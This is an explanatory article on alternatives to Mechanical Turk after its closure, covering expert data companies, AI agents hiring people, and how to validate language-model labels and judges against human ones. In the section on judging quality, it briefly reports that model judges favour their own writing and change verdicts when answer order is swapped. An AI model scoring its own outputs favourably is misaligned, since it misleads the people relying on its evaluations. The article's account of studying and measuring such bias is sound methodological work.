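A company with 10,000 pairs to judge can no longer use Mechanical Turk. It can hire people from a research panel, pay specialists through a data company, or use an AI model, which costs a fraction of a cent per answer. The right choice depends mostly on whether the question has a checkable answer and how much knowledge it requires.

### How Mechanical Turk closed

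Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and assured existing users that the change would not affect them. Less than four weeks after that date, it announced that the whole service would close on 30 September.

Two related Amazon services also lost the workforce. SageMaker Ground Truth helps companies label training data, and Augmented AI sends a model's output to people for review. Both stopped taking new customers on 30 July, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported. Since the closure, according to Amazon, neither can send work to Mechanical Turk's workers. Ground Truth also let customers use their own staff or an outside vendor, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business.)

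Amazon's notice attributed the shutdown to an "assessment" that it did not describe. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) found no specific reason and no official replacement. Others have offered three explanations. Pawloski, the Turkopticon organiser, wrote in In These Times that Amazon had been divesting for years while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific gained market share. TechRepublic noted that AI systems now do some of the simple tasks. The Decoder argued that workers' own use of language models had made the platform less valuable as a source of human data.

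These explanations are compatible, but none comes from anyone who took part in the decision, and the third relies heavily on a 2023 experiment with 46 summaries. Amazon closed three services to new customers on the same day, so it may have been retreating from human labelling in general, not just from one ageing website. Some demand remained. Pawloski said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk, and they had 35 days to find an alternative, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

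### Panels and specialist companies

Prolific is the closest substitute for many requesters. By its own count, it has more than 200,000 active participants with verified identities. It requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. In late 2025, Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* gave its usual fee as 42.8% for companies and 33.3% for academic and non-profit customers. The shop's 50,000 answers at 10 cents each would therefore cost $7,140, compared with $6,000 on Mechanical Turk. The higher fee may still be good value, since Douglas and colleagues found a much larger share of usable respondents on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk.

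AI developers have changed the makeup of Prolific's participant panel. *Prolific*, by the investment researcher Sacra, estimates the company's annualised revenue at $350 million in April 2026 and credits a shift from academic studies towards AI evaluation and specialist data. Experts now make up 30% of participants, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

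Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit lawyers, doctors, bankers and screenwriters to train and test AI. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, which circulates in a copy titled *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), describes the work through interviews with more than 30 people. A specialist might write a request that makes a model fail, then an ideal answer, then a *rubric*, a detailed checklist of what a good answer must contain. Other people grade models' answers against the rubric. One such task can take several hours, so it is no longer a micro-task, but the buyer can afford it because a single rubric can be used to grade many answers.

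The companies' workforce figures are hard to interpret, as Amazon's 500,000 was. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), puts the company's network at more than five million experts and its valuation at $20 billion. The investigation, published earlier in the year, cited the company's own figure of about 30,000 people working in a typical week. Most of the five million have probably signed up without having regular work.

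Mercor's revenue is better evidence of demand. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting on a financial document. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, so customers pay a mark-up of about 50% on much higher wages.

How much higher depends on the company as well as the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks job adverts on these companies' websites and calculates the median advertised rate for each. The table shows its figures for early December 2026.

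| Field | Highest company median, per hour | Lowest company median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the gap arises because the companies recruit in different countries, but it remains large among jobs open to Americans. For those jobs, the highest-paying company typically advertised more than four times the rate of the lowest-paying. PYMNTS reports that, at the high extreme, recruiters offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour.

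An advertised rate also doesn't show how many hours are available. One writer in the investigation lost her first project two days after she started, and thousands of people whose $21-an-hour job ended were then offered the same job at $16. A buyer should therefore expect some turnover among specialists and give each new group the same training and test pairs as the last.

### AI agents that hire people

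RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, post tasks and pay for the results. Programs could already hire people through Mechanical Turk, but a human requester wrote the question beforehand. On RentAHuman, the agent is supposed to decide what it needs a person to do. An agent working for the shop might pay somebody to visit a warehouse and photograph the storage size printed on a phone's box.

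On RentAHuman, far more people have offered to work than AI agents have asked for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 active public tasks on 20 February, when the site's headline figure was 12,049. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

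People as well as agents post tasks on RentAHuman, and some of the tasks are nonsense, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings from the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Among listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots, 75% required physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55% among listings from accounts labelled as human. That fits with agents mostly needing people for their physical presence rather than their judgement, but the labels come from the platform, and a listing does not show that anybody did the job.

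Rentahuman describes real uses, such as recording household chores to train robots and helping to run a laundromat that an AI manages, but it gives no count of completed jobs. For now, the service is an experiment and is not suited to collecting 50,000 dependable answers.

### Can a model do the workers' job?

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) provide the best-known early evidence in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles to compare ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on judgements such as whether a text was relevant to content moderation, what position it took and what topic it covered. ChatGPT received the same instructions as the workers and no examples. On average, its labels were correct about 25 percentage points more often than the workers' labels. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the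 price of a worker's label.

"Right" meant agreeing with two trained annotators, and the comparison counted only texts on which those two agreed, which leaves out the most ambiguous ones. The workers were also a weak baseline, since they agreed with each other only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained annotators. ChatGPT agreed with itself up to 97% of the time, but a model that repeats its own mistakes would do that too. The study shows convincingly that ChatGPT beat the workers Mechanical Turk supplied in those years, but not that it beat careful people.

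*Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (Peeters, Steiner and Bizer, 2023) tested models on a job much closer to the shop's, and its data included several sets of product listings. With few examples or none, the best models did about as well as older software that had trained on thousands of labelled pairs. But no wording of the question was best for every model and dataset, so a shop has to test its wording on its own listings. Current models are considerably stronger, though not at every kind of judgement. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, a specialist system still clearly beat GPT-5.4.

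### Testing the model against the people it would replace

Accuracy is simple to measure with an answer key. When only several people's answers are available, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a procedure for checking whether a model agrees with the group about as well as a member of the group does.

Suppose three careful workers each judge 100 pairs. The shop sets aside the first worker's answers and compares both that worker and the model with the other two. On 87 pairs, the worker and the model agree with the other two equally well. The worker agrees better on eight and the model on five, so the model is 3 points behind. The test allows a small deficit because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points when the people are crowd workers and 20 when they are experts, whose time costs more. If the model's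 true deficit were 10 points, a result this good would occur less than 3% of the time, so the model wins this round. The shop repeats the comparison for the other two workers, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins at least half of the rounds.

When six models were tested on ten datasets of text and images, some passed on some tasks and failed on others, and the wording of the prompt affected the result. The test is practical because it needs only a modest number of labelled items. But like other measures of agreement, it can't detect mistakes that everybody shares, so a model that repeats the workers' mistakes will pass.

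Using several models does not remove this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on a question with three wrong options would match a third of the time. A vote among several models therefore has the same weakness as a vote among workers who share a mistake.

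### When an accurate model gives a false finding

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, and even a small error rate can seriously distort the comparison. Suppose the shop wants to know which of two suppliers sends more duplicate listings. It has 5,000 pairs from each, and the true duplicate rate is 5% for both. The model identifies every duplicate, but it also wrongly labels 1% of the first supplier's non-duplicate pairs and 3% of the second's as "same product", perhaps because the second supplier writes vaguer titles.

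The model is about 98% accurate overall, yet its output gives duplicate rates of 5.95% and 7.85% for the two suppliers. By a standard statistical test, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the suppliers had the same true rate. The test accounts for chance in which pairs the shop sampled, but not for differences in the model's error rates between suppliers.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Conclusions based on the models' labels differed from those based on human labels for about a third of hypotheses with the best models, and about half with small ones. The errors included both false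 findings and missed ones, and were most common where the true difference was small.

A researcher who tries a few models and rewords the request a few times can usually find a combination that makes a chosen result look significant. Doing this on purpose is "hacking", but an honest researcher can accidentally do the same by adjusting the request until the results look sensible. The best protection is to choose the model and wording using a set of human-labelled items before looking at the comparison of interest.

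The benchmark was human labels, which also contain errors, and the models are now more than a year old. Baumann and colleagues found that more accurate models carried less risk. But the suppliers example depends on where the mistakes occur, so higher overall accuracy reduces the risk without removing it.

### Judging quality and reporting opinions

Developers also use models instead of people to give preference ratings on other models' answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models also tended to score their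 own writing higher than people did.

Agreement between models and people varies a great deal from task to task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets and found that agreement depended on which quality the model was judging and how expert the human judges were. Using a model also doesn't solve the problem of undefined qualities that Chehbouni and colleagues describe. If it is unclear what people's ratings of "fluency" measure, it is just as unclear what a model's matching ratings measure.

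A buyer can cheaply measure how many verdicts depend on position by asking about each pair of answers in both orders, and can avoid the most direct form of favouritism by using a judge from a different developer. Only ratings from the people who will use the product can show whether the judge's verdicts resemble theirs.

Questions about people's opinions are harder to hand over to an AI model. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as imaginary Americans with given ages, incomes and politics, and compared the results with a large national survey. The average feelings towards various social groups were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little. When the researchers used each set of answers to estimate how personal characteristics relate to those feelings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly between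 the two sets, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did much better in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by giving a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person it imitated. The model predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This method could help researchers try new questions on a group they already know well. But it required more than 1,000 long interviews with real people, so it doesn't replace human data.

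### Letting the model label and people check

For checkable questions, a buyer can usually combine a model with people instead of choosing between them. The model labels everything, and people check the doubtful cases and a random sample of the cases that seemed certain. Ground Truth's automated labelling followed the first half of this plan, using software to decide which items needed a person.

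The shop first needs to identify doubtful pairs. A model's stated confidence may be unreliable, so the shop has two models from different developers label each pair and treats any pair they disagree on as doubtful. Even at Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 price, 20,000 labels cost less than $60. Suppose the pairs divide as follows.

| What the models say | Pairs | What an employee checks | True duplicates |
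|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 600 | All 600 | 150 |
| Both say "same product" | 450 | All 450, since an error deletes a page | 430 |
| Both say "different products" | 8,950 | A random 500 | 5 in the sample |

A hurried buyer would skip the third row, but two models can miss the same duplicate, and checking their disagreements will not find it. The sample contained 5 duplicates in 500, or 1%, so the shop estimates that both models missed about 90 duplicates among all 8,950 pairs. It adds these to the 580 it has found for certain and corrects its estimate of the total to 670. Allowing for chance in the sample, the models could have missed between about 40 and 210 duplicates, which would put the total between about 620 and 790.

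If the employee had checked 1,550 randomly chosen pairs without a model, the shop could have estimated the total roughly as precisely, but would have found only about 100 of the duplicates.

As in any audit, the employee should not see the models' answers. If a second person independently judges the 500 sampled pairs, all of the checking takes about 34 hours and costs $1,367 at $40 an hour. An employee could judge all 10,000 pairs once for $2,222, and adding the same audit would raise that to $2,889. The mixed design therefore costs roughly half as much for a job of this size. The saving grows with the job, because the random sample can stay at about 500 pairs even if the catalogue has a million.

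The same correction works for any average or percentage. The corrected figure is the model's figure for the whole dataset plus the average difference (people's label minus the model's) in a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version in *Prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, but it is more precise if the model is good, because most of the differences are then zero. To compare two suppliers, the shop must draw a sample from each, or the correction will miss the difference in error rates that caused the false finding.

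The shop can check the doubtful pairs more often, as long as it knows each pair's chance of selection. If it checks half of the doubtful pairs and a twentieth of the others, each doubtful pair it checks counts as 2 pairs in the calculation, and each of the others counts as 20. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) used a model's confidence to choose items in this way and needed over 25% fewer human labels in three studies of language.

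Baumann and colleagues found that the common corrections reduced false findings but caused researchers to miss more real ones, because the corrected margin of error is wider. A larger human sample remedies this. The shop should also draw a new sample whenever it rewrites its request to the model, since a request adjusted to fit the old 500 pairs will score better on them than on the rest.

### Matching the judge to the question

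| Kind of question | Example | Who should answer | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable and easy | Do these listings show the same phone? | A model, with people on the doubtful pairs | People judge a random sample, including pairs on which the models agree |
| Checkable but expert | Does this contract let the tenant leave early? | A specialist, or a model whose answers specialists check | Two specialists judge a sample separately, then discuss their differences |
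| Subjective | Which of these two replies is kinder? | Several people from the group the product is for; a model only for further items, once it has passed a test against them | Swap the order, repeat some questions weeks later, and report the split |
| About human opinion itself | How satisfied are you with your bank? | The bank's customers; a model only to try out the wording | Confirm who the respondents are and whether they resemble the customers as a whole |
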